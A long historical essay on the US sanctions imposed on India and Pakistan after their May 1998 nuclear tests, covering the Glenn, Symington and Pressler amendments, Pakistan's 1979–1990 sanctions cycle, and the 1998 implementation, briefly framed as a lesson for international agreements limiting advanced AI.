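# The sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, and how they were lifted

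## The May 1998 nuclear tests and the rules in force

In May 1998 India announced five underground nuclear explosions, and Pakistan followed with its own tests within three weeks. The Glenn Amendment (Section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act) left President Bill Clinton almost no choice but to impose US economic and military sanctions on both countries. Congress and the White House then lifted the sanctions in stages. Congress exempted farm credits within nine weeks, and President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear-related sanctions on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the 11 September attacks, when the United States wanted both countries' help against the Taliban, the movement that ruled most of Afghanistan.

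The United States had written the penalty into law in advance and applied it as planned, but then needed help from the countries it was punishing. States that agree to limit the development of advanced AI could face the same difficulty if they need help from a member that breaks the limit.

### What India and Pakistan did

India had tested a nuclear device once before, in May 1974, and then observed a voluntary moratorium for 24 years. On 11 May 1998 it set off what it described as three devices at once at the Pokharan range, in the desert near the Pakistani border. It announced two smaller explosions on 13 May. Indian scientists said the largest device was thermonuclear, meaning that a fission bomb set off a fusion reaction, and put its yield at about 43 kilotons, equal to 43,000 tons of TNT. They put the yield of a plain fission device at 12 kilotons and that of each of the other three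 at less than one kiloton.

The Indian prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, wrote to Clinton that India's security was deteriorating, and alluded to China and Pakistan. Many analysts attributed the timing of the tests to domestic politics. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party had taken office in late March at the head of a weak 13-party coalition, and a nuclear test was popular. *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, a November 1998 report by the US Congressional Research Service, describes both explanations. The tests surprised US intelligence. The report also notes that Indian leaders had reportedly assured American officials in April that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

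Clinton then sent a team under his deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, to persuade Pakistan not to test in response. It is not clear what the Americans offered, though press reports often mentioned a settlement over F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered and never received. On 28 May Pakistan announced five explosions in its western province of Balochistan, and on 30 May a sixth. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif called the decision to test inevitable. Pakistan responded so quickly that its scientists had probably been ready for some time and were waiting for a political order.

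Outside experts doubted many of the claims. The seismologist Terry Wallace estimated from seismic records that the 11 May explosion had a total yield of 10 to 15 kilotons. He found no sign of more than one blast that day, or of any explosion on 13 May. American officials thought that India's thermonuclear device had either failed or not been thermonuclear. They also suspected that Pakistan had fired two devices on 28 May, not the five it claimed.

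The yield and number of blasts did not affect the sanctions, because the Glenn Amendment depends only on whether a state has detonated a nuclear explosive device. Clinton's formal findings, which the U.S. Code lists under *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, cite only the 11 May explosion for India and the 28 May explosion for Pakistan. It was unusually clear that the law applied, partly because both governments wanted publicity and had proudly announced their tests, so nobody had to prove them. If India had kept quiet about its 13 May tests, Wallace's instruments would not have revealed them.

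### Why neither state broke a treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the main international rule against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under it, nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons but must not help others get them, and in Article VI they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III they accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work.

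Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China's first explosion came in 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff, and India's came in 1974. Because the date is fixed, no later explosion or growth in its arsenal can make a country a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Only an amendment could do that, and Article VIII requires a majority of all the parties to approve one, including every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty.

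This is why American officials still called India a non-nuclear-weapon state after it declared that it had proved its capability for a nuclear weapons programme. They were describing its legal status, not denying the explosions. Talbott said in November 1998 that Washington would not concede "even by implication" that either country had become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

Articles II and III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bind only states that have joined it, and neither India nor Pakistan had. India had always rejected the treaty as discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Pakistan's traditional position was that it would sign when India did. Neither country had signed the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has still not entered into force. India's moratorium was a policy that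 its government could change. So although the tests alarmed much of the world, they broke no treaty commitment against testing. Nor does any of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's eleven articles set a penalty for breach.

The American penalty came from American law alone. Congress had written the treaty's definition into the Glenn Amendment, which counts any country that is not a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX(3) as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The United States therefore punished India and Pakistan for breaking a rule that neither had accepted. This was lawful because most of what it withdrew, such as aid, arms sales, export licences and government credit, was its own to give. Other governments that wanted to act had to find their own grounds and measures.

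India and Pakistan had not broken an agreement they had signed. Their case is closer to a powerful state enforcing its own preference than to the members of an agreement punishing another member, which limits how far its lessons apply to broken agreements. This difference may make punishing a signatory either easier or harder. A signatory that cheats cannot claim that it never accepted the rule, which was India's best argument. But the Glenn Amendment took effect without any other country's consent, while the members of a treaty usually have to negotiate over whether a breach took place before they can impose a penalty.

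### Three American laws

The Glenn Amendment was one of three laws through which Congress had tried to restrain new nuclear powers. Each applies to a different stage of a weapons programme. The Symington Amendment covers trade in equipment for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the fissile isotope until the metal can fuel a reactor or, at higher levels, a bomb. The Pressler Amendment covers possession of a finished device, and the Glenn Amendment covers its explosion. The table below combines the statutes with Hathaway's comparison of the three laws in *Confrontation and Retreat*, an account of how Congress reacted to the tests.

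| | Symington Amendment (1976) | Glenn Amendment (1977) | Pressler Amendment (1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Any | Any non-nuclear-weapon state, in the case of a test | Pakistan only |
| Trigger | Supplying or receiving enrichment technology without international safeguards | Detonating a nuclear explosive device, among other acts | No yearly certificate from the President that Pakistan has no nuclear device |
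| Penalty | End of most economic and military aid | End of most aid, arms sales and government credit; limits on bank loans, international lending and exports | At first, end of most aid and arms; from February 1996, military aid and arms only |
| President's way out in May 1998 | Certify that vital US interests are at stake and that the country has given reliable assurances against building weapons | Delay of 30 days; a waiver only if Congress votes to allow it | The certificate itself |

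The laws differ most in what happens when a President does nothing. Under the Symington Amendment, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, aid continues until the President determines that a country has traded in enrichment technology outside safeguards. An administration can therefore keep aid going by delaying that determination. The Pressler Amendment, in the same title, reverses this default for Pakistan by barring aid unless the President certifies each year that the country has no nuclear explosive device and that the aid will significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

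Like the Symington Amendment, the Glenn Amendment requires a presidential determination before sanctions apply, but a government that has just announced a nuclear test on television leaves the President nothing to determine. Once he has made the finding, he must report it to Congress and impose the sanctions "forthwith", and he may not delegate the decision. Such sanctions are called automatic because a defined event brings on a defined penalty, with little or no room for judgement. The Glenn Amendment is also the broadest of the three. Like the other two, it stops American aid and arms, but it also forbids American banks to lend to the offending government and commits the United States to oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank.

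Pakistan had been under Pressler Amendment sanctions since October 1990, so the United States had little military aid left to withdraw when Pakistan tested. The amendment applies only to Pakistan, so India had never been sanctioned under it.

### What a sanction is meant to do

People who disagree about whether the 1998 sanctions worked often disagree about what they were for. Sanctions can deter an act by threatening a penalty beforehand. They can press a state that has already acted to undo what it did, or at least go no further. They can also discourage other states from breaking the rule by showing that it is enforced.

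The US State Department claimed more or less all of these aims in a fact sheet of 18 June 1998, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. According to the fact sheet, Washington wanted to send a message to "would-be nuclear testers" and to have the greatest possible influence on India and Pakistan. It also wanted to target governments more than people and to limit the damage to other American interests. These last two aims limited how hard Washington would press, and they were part of the policy from its first weeks.

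The threat of sanctions had already failed to deter India and Pakistan when the fact sheet was written. American law had threatened sanctions for testing in some form since 1977, and India tested anyway. Pakistan's decision is stronger evidence against the threat, because American sanctions on India had been in force for fifteen days when Sharif gave his order. He knew Pakistan would face sanctions too, and judged that holding back would be politically worse. But these two failures do not show how well the threat worked overall, since a government that considers a test and decides against it seldom says so. The nearest thing to a success in South Asia came in late 1995, when the United States detected Indian preparations for a test and India reportedly backed away after strong American diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service credits that diplomacy and does not mention the threat of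 sanctions, so the episode is weak evidence that the law deterred testing.

The tests could not be undone, so the State Department instead asked India and Pakistan to stop testing, sign the test ban at once, refrain from deploying nuclear weapons or testing missiles, join talks on ending the production of bomb material, restrict sensitive exports and reduce their tensions, including those over Kashmir. It did not ask them to give up their weapons. The Congressional Research Service judged that a rollback of the two programmes looked "highly visionary". The second aim, reversal, had therefore shrunk to containment within six weeks of the first test.

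Some observers argued for broad and painful sanctions as a lesson to other countries, even if India and Pakistan never changed their policies. The argument has some logic, because a third country weighing its own test would care about how much the penalty hurts and how long it lasts, and hardly at all about how the sanctioned country behaves.

Once a state has committed the offence, changing its conduct and making an example of it call for opposite policies. To change its conduct, the government imposing the sanction has to be willing to lift it in return for the right steps, and the target has to believe that it will. To set an example for other states, the government should keep the penalty in place, or at least make relief slow and difficult to get. A government that lifts the sanction in exchange for a signature on a treaty weakens the example but gains a real concession. If it instead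 lifts the sanction for unrelated reasons, such as its farmers wanting to sell wheat or its generals wanting an air corridor, it gets no nuclear concession, and other states learn that a penalty can lapse without one.

The speed of the relief therefore matters to all three aims. The dates below run from the day Clinton imposed sanctions on India. All come from the statutes and presidential determinations listed in the U.S. Code except the announcement of 7 November 1998, which was a White House statement.

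| Date | Event | Days since sanctions on India |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 1998 | Sanctions on India | 0 |
| 30 May 1998 | Sanctions on Pakistan | 17 |
| 14 July 1998 | Farm exemption | 62 |
| 7 November 1998 | Waiver announced | 178 |
| 1 December 1998 | Waiver signed | 202 |
| 27 October 1999 | Waiver under the permanent authority | 532 |
| 22 September 2001 | Waiver of the remaining nuclear-related sanctions | 1,228 |

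## Pakistan, 1979–1990: sanctions waived for the Afghan war and then restored

Pakistan had already gone through one cycle of American nuclear sanctions and relief before its 1998 tests. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 over a secret uranium enrichment plant. It resumed aid on a far larger scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and cut it off again in October 1990, about twenty months after the last Soviet troops left. The dates alone suggest that Washington enforced sanctions only when it could do without Pakistan's help. Declassified records support this for the relief of the 1980s, but the second cutoff has other plausible causes.

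### The cutoff of April 1979

Pakistan secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after losing a war to India in 1971. American intelligence expected it to use plutonium extracted from spent reactor fuel. In 1978 British customs officials noticed suspicious purchases, which led to the discovery of a plant at Kahuta where Pakistan meant to enrich uranium instead. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen the plans from a European enrichment company in the Netherlands. The American side of this account comes from *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a set of declassified documents with commentary by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government records.

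In January 1979 US officials had strong evidence that Pakistan was importing enrichment technology outside safeguards, but they decided not to invoke the Symington Amendment because of the "critical importance of Pakistan". The shah's government was collapsing in neighbouring Iran, and State Department talking points from that month, also published by the National Security Archive, refer to a "critical dilemma" and mention Iran alongside it. The department hoped that Congress would amend the law to give it more time.

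The United States first tried diplomacy, which failed. On 24 January the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed satellite photographs of Kahuta to General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler. Zia called the accusation ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit any site they liked. His foreign ministry withdrew the offer because India also refused inspections. When Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in early March, neither Zia nor his foreign minister denied that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb, and both refused to stop. Two assistant secretaries proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid to persuade Pakistan to stop. Their colleagues rejected it, partly because Congress would never accept it.

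On 17 March the State Department's legal adviser, Herbert Hansell, found "convincing evidence" of a violation, and on 6 April the United States announced that it had suspended aid. The administration stopped making new commitments but went on paying out money it had already committed, and senior officials agreed not to "go beyond the legal requirements". *Pakistan blasts U.S. after $45M in aid is cut off* (1979), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported a Pakistani government spokesman's complaint that India, Israel and South Africa all had nuclear capability and that Washington had not treated them the same way.

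Before the United States announced the cutoff, a working group of American officials had concluded that sanctions alone would not change Zia's mind, since his programme was a response to India's. In November 1979 the special ambassador on non-proliferation, Gerard Smith, asked the British, French, Dutch and West German governments to take a harder line and found "little enthusiasm". When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the cutoff had been in force for less than nine months and had had no visible effect on Kahuta.

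### Aid for the Afghan war

Pakistan was the obvious route for weapons to the Afghan resistance, and the United States quickly changed its priorities. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue "aside for the time being" and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan. President Jimmy Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, with no nuclear concession in return. Zia called the sum "peanuts" and asked for more money and a guarantee against Indian attack. According to CIA analysts, Pakistani officials now believed that Washington was "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability".

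In 1981, President Ronald Reagan's administration agreed to a package of about $3.2 billion in military and economic aid to Pakistan for the years up to 1987, eight times Carter's offer, and allowed it to buy F-16 fighters. A second package, of about $4 billion, was to cover the next six years. Because Pakistan was still enriching uranium, any aid required relief from the Symington Amendment, and Congress provided a five-year waiver. Hathaway notes that American aid between 1982 and 1990 was possible only through presidential waivers.

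Congress required that aid stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. When Senator Mark Hatfield asked what the administration would do in that case, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said only that it would "in all probability" cut aid.

Officials also argued that aid would help non-proliferation. They held that Pakistan wanted a bomb because it feared India, so modern conventional weapons and reliable American support would give it less reason to build one. They also expected arms sales to give Washington access to Zia and supplies it could threaten to withhold. The State Department's intelligence bureau was less hopeful. In March 1981 it warned that "Pakistan will not give up this program", whatever the state of relations, though Pakistan might agree not to test. The administration settled for trying to prevent a test. The documents for these years appear in the Wilson Center's *New Documents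 Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

Zia gave many assurances, but American intelligence contradicted them almost at once. In the spring of 1982 it found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres of the kind used in bombs. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in July and again in October. Zia denied everything and gave his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear device. Walters wrote that if Zia knew the facts, he was the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". In a November memorandum, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Shultz also noted Zia's "essential role" in Afghanistan in the memorandum.

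In December 1982 Reagan told Zia in person that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel outside them. In a September 1984 letter he added a five percent limit on enrichment, which is enough for a power reactor and far too little for a bomb. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) traces the argument over the letter's wording. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid because he feared that vaguer language would lead Zia to expect American money even while stockpiling weapons. Reagan wrote that higher enrichment would have "the same significance" as the other forbidden acts, but left out the threat. In his reply, Zia denied any intention to make a bomb and did not mention the five percent limit.

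### The yearly certificate

Congress was losing patience, and in 1985 several senators wanted a tighter condition on aid. Senator John Glenn, who had sponsored the 1977 law on testing, proposed that the President certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The administration would have had great trouble certifying that, and its supporters in Congress instead passed a weaker text backed by Senator Larry Pressler of South Dakota. It required the President to certify each year only that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that aid would make it less likely to possess one. Pakistan could therefore enrich uranium, buy parts and design a weapon without losing aid, provided it did not possess one.

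Reagan signed the Pressler Amendment on 8 August 1985. Pressler later wrote that the administration had asked for the law, and that he was "astounded" when Reagan never enforced it. But Reagan had nothing to enforce as long as he signed the certificate.

Evidence of Pakistan's progress soon made the certification awkward to sign. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. In June 1986 Adelman wrote that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough for "one or more nuclear devices". He said Zia had lied again and would keep believing that he could lie "with impunity" unless Reagan made him choose between aid and enrichment. A State Department briefing book the next month estimated that Kahuta could produce enough material for several devices a year, but gave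 the department's assessment that Pakistan "does not possess a device". Reagan certified on 27 October that Pakistan did not have one. *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a press article preserved in CIA files, said that intelligence considered reliable inside the administration described "dramatic progress" towards a weapon.

The certificate's first claim, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, may have been literally true. The Defense Intelligence Agency had only an unconfirmed report of a finished weapon, and a country can have the uranium and the design without having put them together. The second claim, that American aid would reduce the risk of Pakistan getting a device, is much harder to defend, because Pakistan moved steadily closer to a bomb while it received the aid. Congress later adopted a stricter definition for its sanctions on testing. *Nuclear Sanctions*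 (Grimmett, 2001) explains that the 1994 statute counts a nuclear explosive device "whether assembled or disassembled".

The policy came under more strain in July 1987, when American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national who had tried to buy beryllium, a metal used in bomb triggers, and a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. A 1985 law sponsored by Representative Stephen Solarz required the United States to end aid to any government whose agents illegally sought American material for nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the dispute that followed. Adelman wanted to cut aid and restore it only if Pakistan stopped the smuggling and accepted verification of the five percent limit. The State Department opposed any "hasty reaction", arguing that it would weaken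 Reagan's position in talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan. In August Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that American information put enrichment at Kahuta above 90 percent. Zia laughed off the charge and asked Armacost to accept his word.

On 17 December 1987, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Less than two weeks later the State Department's intelligence chief, Morton Abramowitz, wrote that the smuggling network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan acknowledged that the Solarz law applied to Pakistan and then waived it, citing strategic interests and a Pakistani promise to tighten its purchasing rules.

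Congress was divided over a tougher response. Representative James Leach thought the Solarz law was badly designed because it put an administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver became almost inevitable. He preferred a partial cut in aid. Congress did let the Symington waiver lapse in the autumn of 1987, which briefly halted new aid. It then renewed the waiver for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had asked for, so that it would expire in 1990.

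### October 1990 and the undelivered fighters

President George H. W. Bush signed the certificate on 5 October 1989, using the law's own wording. Some officials later admitted in interviews that they knew Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier American limits by then. The certificate covered one fiscal year. Bush did not sign another when the next fiscal year began in October 1990, so the ban on aid and arms took effect automatically.

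The most visible result was a dispute over F-16s. Pakistan had received some under the agreement of the early 1980s and had later ordered more. In June 1995, Pressler told the Senate that the United States still had not delivered 28 of them (Congressional Record, 1995). Pakistan had paid about $600 million for the aircraft, according to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal. President Clinton promised Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto that he would try to get Congress to release the planes or return the money, but the White House cautioned that neither would happen soon. Pakistan waited until the end of 1998 for a settlement.

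Fair (2011), in *The U.S.-Pakistan F-16 fiasco*, calls the F-16 the most important aircraft in Pakistan's air force and the most likely to carry a nuclear weapon. This is one reason members of Congress would not let the sale go through. According to Arms Control Wonk's *F-16s to Pakistan* (2005), however, the Bush administration had argued in 1989 that the aircraft it was selling could not carry nuclear weapons and that Pakistan could not adapt them to do so. The Pressler Amendment's ban covered all military equipment once the certificate lapsed, whether or not it could carry nuclear weapons. When Congress later released other equipment that Pakistan had ordered before October 1990, it kept the ban on the F-16s, and the exception remains in the U.S. Code's *22 USC 2375*.

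The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the administration had still allowed American companies to sell arms to Pakistan commercially after the cutoff. Secretary of State James Baker said his department's lawyers read the law as covering only government sales. Glenn called the sales potential violations and said he had learned of them from a reporter.

### Why the certificates stopped

Pakistan's usefulness in the Afghan war explains the sanctions relief of the early 1980s well, because officials gave it as their reason at the time. Pakistan's nuclear conduct had not improved between April 1979 and January 1980, but the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The war also explains the waiver of January 1988, which came after the Pervez verdict and after the State Department had told Congress that Afghanistan was the reason for caution.

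The explanation fits 1990 less well. Soviet troops finished leaving in February 1989, yet Bush certified Pakistan nearly eight months later. The United States was still arming the Afghan resistance against the communist government in Kabul, so Pakistan had lost only some of its value by then. The change of president explains even less, since Bush had been in office for most of a year when he signed the certification.

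The strongest rival explanation for the return of sanctions is Pakistan's own nuclear progress. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), a nuclear history archive's summary of a confidential British diplomatic report from after the Gulf War, describes a visit to Islamabad by the American official Reginald Bartholomew. Washington had set three conditions for resuming certification. Pakistan said it had stopped producing highly enriched uranium and had stopped turning it into metal, but that domestic politics ruled out destroying the bomb cores and other components it already held. Bartholomew replied that no President could certify Pakistan while it had the cores. If Pakistan made them between October 1989 and October 1990, certifying it in 1990 would have been false in a way that it was not in 1989.

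If the cores were older, new intelligence about them could have had the same effect. Another Los Angeles Times (1992) article says that Bush stopped certifying because he concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, which fits either account. The declassified records on policy towards Pakistan are extensive up to early 1988 but sparse after that, so they do not settle when Pakistan made the cores or when Washington found out.

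The cores probably made the certificate impossible to sign, and the end of the Soviet war then removed the motive for finding a way around it. Congress could have voted an exemption, as it had for the Symington Amendment in 1981, but Bartholomew told the Pakistanis that this was now unlikely. The British summary gives the Gulf conflict and the changes in the Soviet Union as reasons. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, the acting head of the arms control agency, had warned that without real nuclear restraint the relationship would be hard to sustain in a "post-Afghanistan environment".

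### What Pakistan could have learned by 1998

The conclusions Pakistani leaders drew must mostly be inferred. The record includes their public complaint in 1979 that the United States treated other countries more leniently, and a 1980 CIA report that they thought Washington had accepted their bomb. It includes no statement by Nawaz Sharif or his generals citing the 1980s as a reason for testing in May 1998.

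Pakistan's leaders could reasonably have concluded that sanctions relief depended on American strategic need. Pakistan got billions of dollars while breaking its assurances. After the cutoff, it said it had met two of the three American conditions, but it got no partial relief because the certification was all or nothing. Still, this history gave them no reason to expect that sanctions for a test would be lifted quickly. In 1998 no war in the region made Pakistan indispensable, and nobody in Islamabad could have planned on one.

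American promises also looked less valuable after 1990. Pakistan had paid for F-16s but received neither the aircraft nor a refund, so an offer to settle the dispute in return for not testing would have sounded like an offer to repay an old debt. Pakistan's generals had also learned, over eight years without most American military aid, that they could manage without it.

Through the 1980s the United States tolerated Pakistan's smuggling, high enrichment of uranium and repeated lies. But Congress had provided that a nuclear test would end aid even during the Afghan war, and Pakistan did not test. The threat may have helped deter it, though Pakistan also had less reason to test while India was holding back. India was no longer holding back when Pakistan tested on 28 May 1998.

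## The Glenn Amendment in May and June 1998

The Glenn Amendment dates from 1977, but Clinton was the first President to impose sanctions under it, against India on 13 May 1998. The law gave him very little choice about imposing them, but his officials had to decide much of what the sanctions covered. They took five weeks to produce a plan and never issued the order they had promised on one of the seven sanctions.

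### Why Congress removed the waiver

The 1977 version allowed the President to waive the sanctions in the national interest. Congress repealed that power in 1981, when Reagan wanted to resume aid to Pakistan. *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* (Rydell, 1999) gives the fullest account. Rydell worked for Senator Glenn's committee, helped draft the 1994 version of the law and writes as its defender. Glenn told the Senate that even contemplating a waiver for a country that had tested would damage the American commitment to non-proliferation. He recalled that India had used American nuclear material in its 1974 explosion, and that the United States had done "absolutely nothing" about it. The Senate voted 51 to 45 to make sanctions mandatory if India or Pakistan tested. Senator Jesse Helms then proposed extending the rule to every country, and the Senate agreed by voice vote.

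Leonard Weiss, Glenn's senior aide at the time, later gave a more specific reason for making the penalty automatic (Morrow and Carriere, 1999, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*). Reagan seemed so determined to fight the Soviet Union through the Afghan resistance that Glenn's side doubted he would punish a Pakistani test while the war went on. On this account, Congress made the penalty automatic because it expected Reagan to make an exception for Pakistan, and the argument that automatic threats deter better came later.

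The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994 kept sanctions mandatory and made them much broader. Glenn argued that American aid had shrunk so much that the threat of losing it was no longer a strong deterrent, so the new law also covered bank loans, government credit and exports. A committee draft of November 1991 had proposed eight sanctions, with a total ban on imports. Congress enacted seven, without the import ban.

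### The trigger and the seven sanctions

The sanctions begin when the President determines that a non-nuclear-weapon state has detonated a nuclear explosive device. A device is anything designed to release more nuclear energy than the explosion of one pound of TNT, so even the smallest device India announced would have counted. The law covers only acts after June 1994, so it excluded India's 1974 test.

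The same section also imposes sanctions on a country that supplies or receives a finished weapon, or that trades in bomb components or design information. For components and designs, the sanctions start only after 30 days, and the President can cancel them without a vote in Congress by certifying that they would seriously harm vital American interests. Rydell describes this more lenient treatment as a compromise that senators reached with the first Bush administration in 1992. A President still needed a vote in Congress to excuse a country that had set off a bomb.

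The table lists the sanctions as they stood in May 1998, from the text that Grimmett, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, reproduces.

| What the United States had to do | What the law exempted in May 1998 |
|---|---|
| End aid under the Foreign Assistance Act | Humanitarian aid; food and other farm goods |
| End government arms sales and licences for commercial arms exports | Nothing |
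| End military financing | Nothing |
| Deny credit, credit guarantees and other financial help from any US government agency | Humanitarian aid; transactions reported to Congress under intelligence oversight rules |
| Oppose loans and technical help from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Nothing directly, though the law refers to a statute that favours lending for basic human needs |
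| Forbid American banks to lend to the country's government | Loans to buy food and other farm goods |
| Ban exports of "specific goods and technology" | Food and other farm goods; transactions reported under intelligence oversight rules |

Congress exempted food from three of the sanctions but not from the ban on government credit, and Pakistan bought most of its American wheat with government credit guarantees. The omission may have been an oversight. Farm-state senators noticed it within weeks, and the exemption they sought became the first change to the law.

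The export ban was also vague about which goods and technology it covered. Industry groups argued that the Commerce Department could restrict only nuclear-related items, but the department read the ban more broadly and included missile technology.

### The delay that Clinton did not use

The law allowed the President to postpone sanctions once for each test. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that imposing them immediately would harm national security. He could then delay them for up to 30 days of continuous session. That count excludes days when either chamber is on a break of more than three days, so the delay could last well beyond a calendar month.

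The certificate also allowed a member of either chamber, during the same period, to introduce a joint resolution letting the President waive the sanctions on the country concerned. The law supplies the resolution's one-sentence text, with blanks for the country and the date. The Senate had to consider the resolution under expedited rules. If it became law, the President could waive any of the seven sanctions after certifying that the sanction would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. For example, he could have kept the arms ban and waived the ban on credit.

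According to Grimmett's legal analysis, the President could not waive the Glenn Amendment's sanctions on his own authority, but the law provided a fast way for Congress to give him that authority if he first asked to delay them. Clinton imposed the sanctions without asking for the delay, and so appeared to give up the fast route as well. Many accounts are less exact and describe the amendment as having no waiver at all. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained that it had "no waiver authority and no flexibility", and Morrow and Carriere write that it did not authorise "waivers of any sort". Albright's description fitted the situation she faced by June, but that situation was partly the result of the administration's choice in May.

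According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials told India after the first explosions that it could avoid sanctions if it renounced further testing and the deployment of nuclear weapons. Clinton presumably had the 30-day delay in mind. India then announced two more explosions on 13 May, and Clinton signed the sanctions that day. He likewise signed the sanctions on Pakistan on 30 May, the day of its second round of tests.

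Even if India had accepted the offer, Clinton could have honoured it on his own authority only while the delay lasted. After that he would have needed Congress, which was hostile in the first days. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing for 13 May on America's growing ties with India, and members of both parties used it to condemn India. A waiver resolution would probably have failed that week. By mid-July the Senate was voting for relief, so a resolution might have done better if the delay had run into late June. However, the expedited rules applied only in the Senate, and the House could still have let the resolution die. Clinton therefore gave up some time and a procedural advantage, but not a usable waiver.

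### A penalty with no end

The Glenn Amendment sets no time limit on the sanctions, names no conditions that the offending country could meet to end them, and gives the President no power to suspend them once they are in force. Grimmett concludes that, unless some other law applied, Congress would have to legislate to end them. The State Department took the same view, as Assistant Secretary Robert Einhorn told senators at a 1998 hearing.

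The drafters did include ways to end sanctions in other parts of the 1994 act. Its sanctions on people who finance nuclear proliferation last at least twelve months and then end if the President makes certain findings. Grimmett found nothing about termination in the act's legislative history. But Rydell quotes a November 1991 committee memorandum on the earlier draft, in which staff were told that after the 30-day delay only a joint resolution or another law could lift the sanctions. At least some of the people who worked on the bill therefore understood and accepted this feature.

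Relief was also harder to obtain because a country can stop making bomb material but cannot undo a nuclear test. Clinton could not rely on his constitutional powers over foreign affairs either. Congress delegates the authority for aid, arms licences and government credit, and Grimmett notes that a President may not use his independent powers to override what Congress has expressly decided in such areas.

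Under the State Department's reading of the law, Clinton could not have lifted the sanctions even if India had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in June 1998. He could have praised India and asked Congress to act.

### From the findings to the June plan

Clinton made his finding on India in a memorandum to the secretary of state, in which he told the relevant agencies to impose the sanctions. He signed an identical one on Pakistan. The amendment required sanctions "forthwith", and in both cases he acted two days after the first explosion.

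The agencies included the State, Defense, Commerce and Treasury departments, the Agency for International Development and three bodies that finance trade or investment. None had regulations for applying the law, because nobody had ever needed any. Grimmett lists several terms that Congress left undefined. Most of the sanctions apply to a "country", and the ban on bank loans applies to the "government of that country", but the law does not specify whether either phrase covers provincial governments or state-owned companies. It also does not define humanitarian aid. The Agency for International Development decided that the term included polio prevention, family planning and some programmes for women, so it continued them.

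The law also did not specify how to treat contracts that US government agencies had signed before the tests. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, stopped new business with India on 13 May and with Pakistan on 1 June, but went ahead with transactions it had already approved. The Overseas Private Investment Corporation, which insures American investors abroad, also honoured its binding commitments. The State Department was much stricter about arms, revoking existing export licences for India and suspending the delivery of equipment it had already approved.

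Exporters waited longest for details of the sanctions. Commerce officials met them on 15 May to preview the measures and issued interim guidance on 28 May and 3 June, but companies still did not know exactly which goods and customers the ban covered.

The State Department announced the full plan on 18 June. It shows how far Washington went to spare ordinary people and protect other American interests, two of the aims in that day's fact sheet. Washington would oppose international loans except those for basic human needs, such as schooling, water and maternal health. Development aid would end, with the exceptions that the law allowed. Commerce's detailed export policy followed on 22 June and had three tiers:

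- It refused all exports of dual-use goods that the United States already controlled for nuclear or missile reasons, whoever the buyer was.
- It restricted other sensitive goods, including computers above a set speed, according to who would use them, with military bodies facing the tightest limits.
- It considered applications for the remaining dual-use goods case by case, and promised to look on them favourably.

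The Commerce Department estimated that the ban would automatically stop only about $7 million of the roughly $5.2 billion in goods that the United States sold to the two countries in a year.

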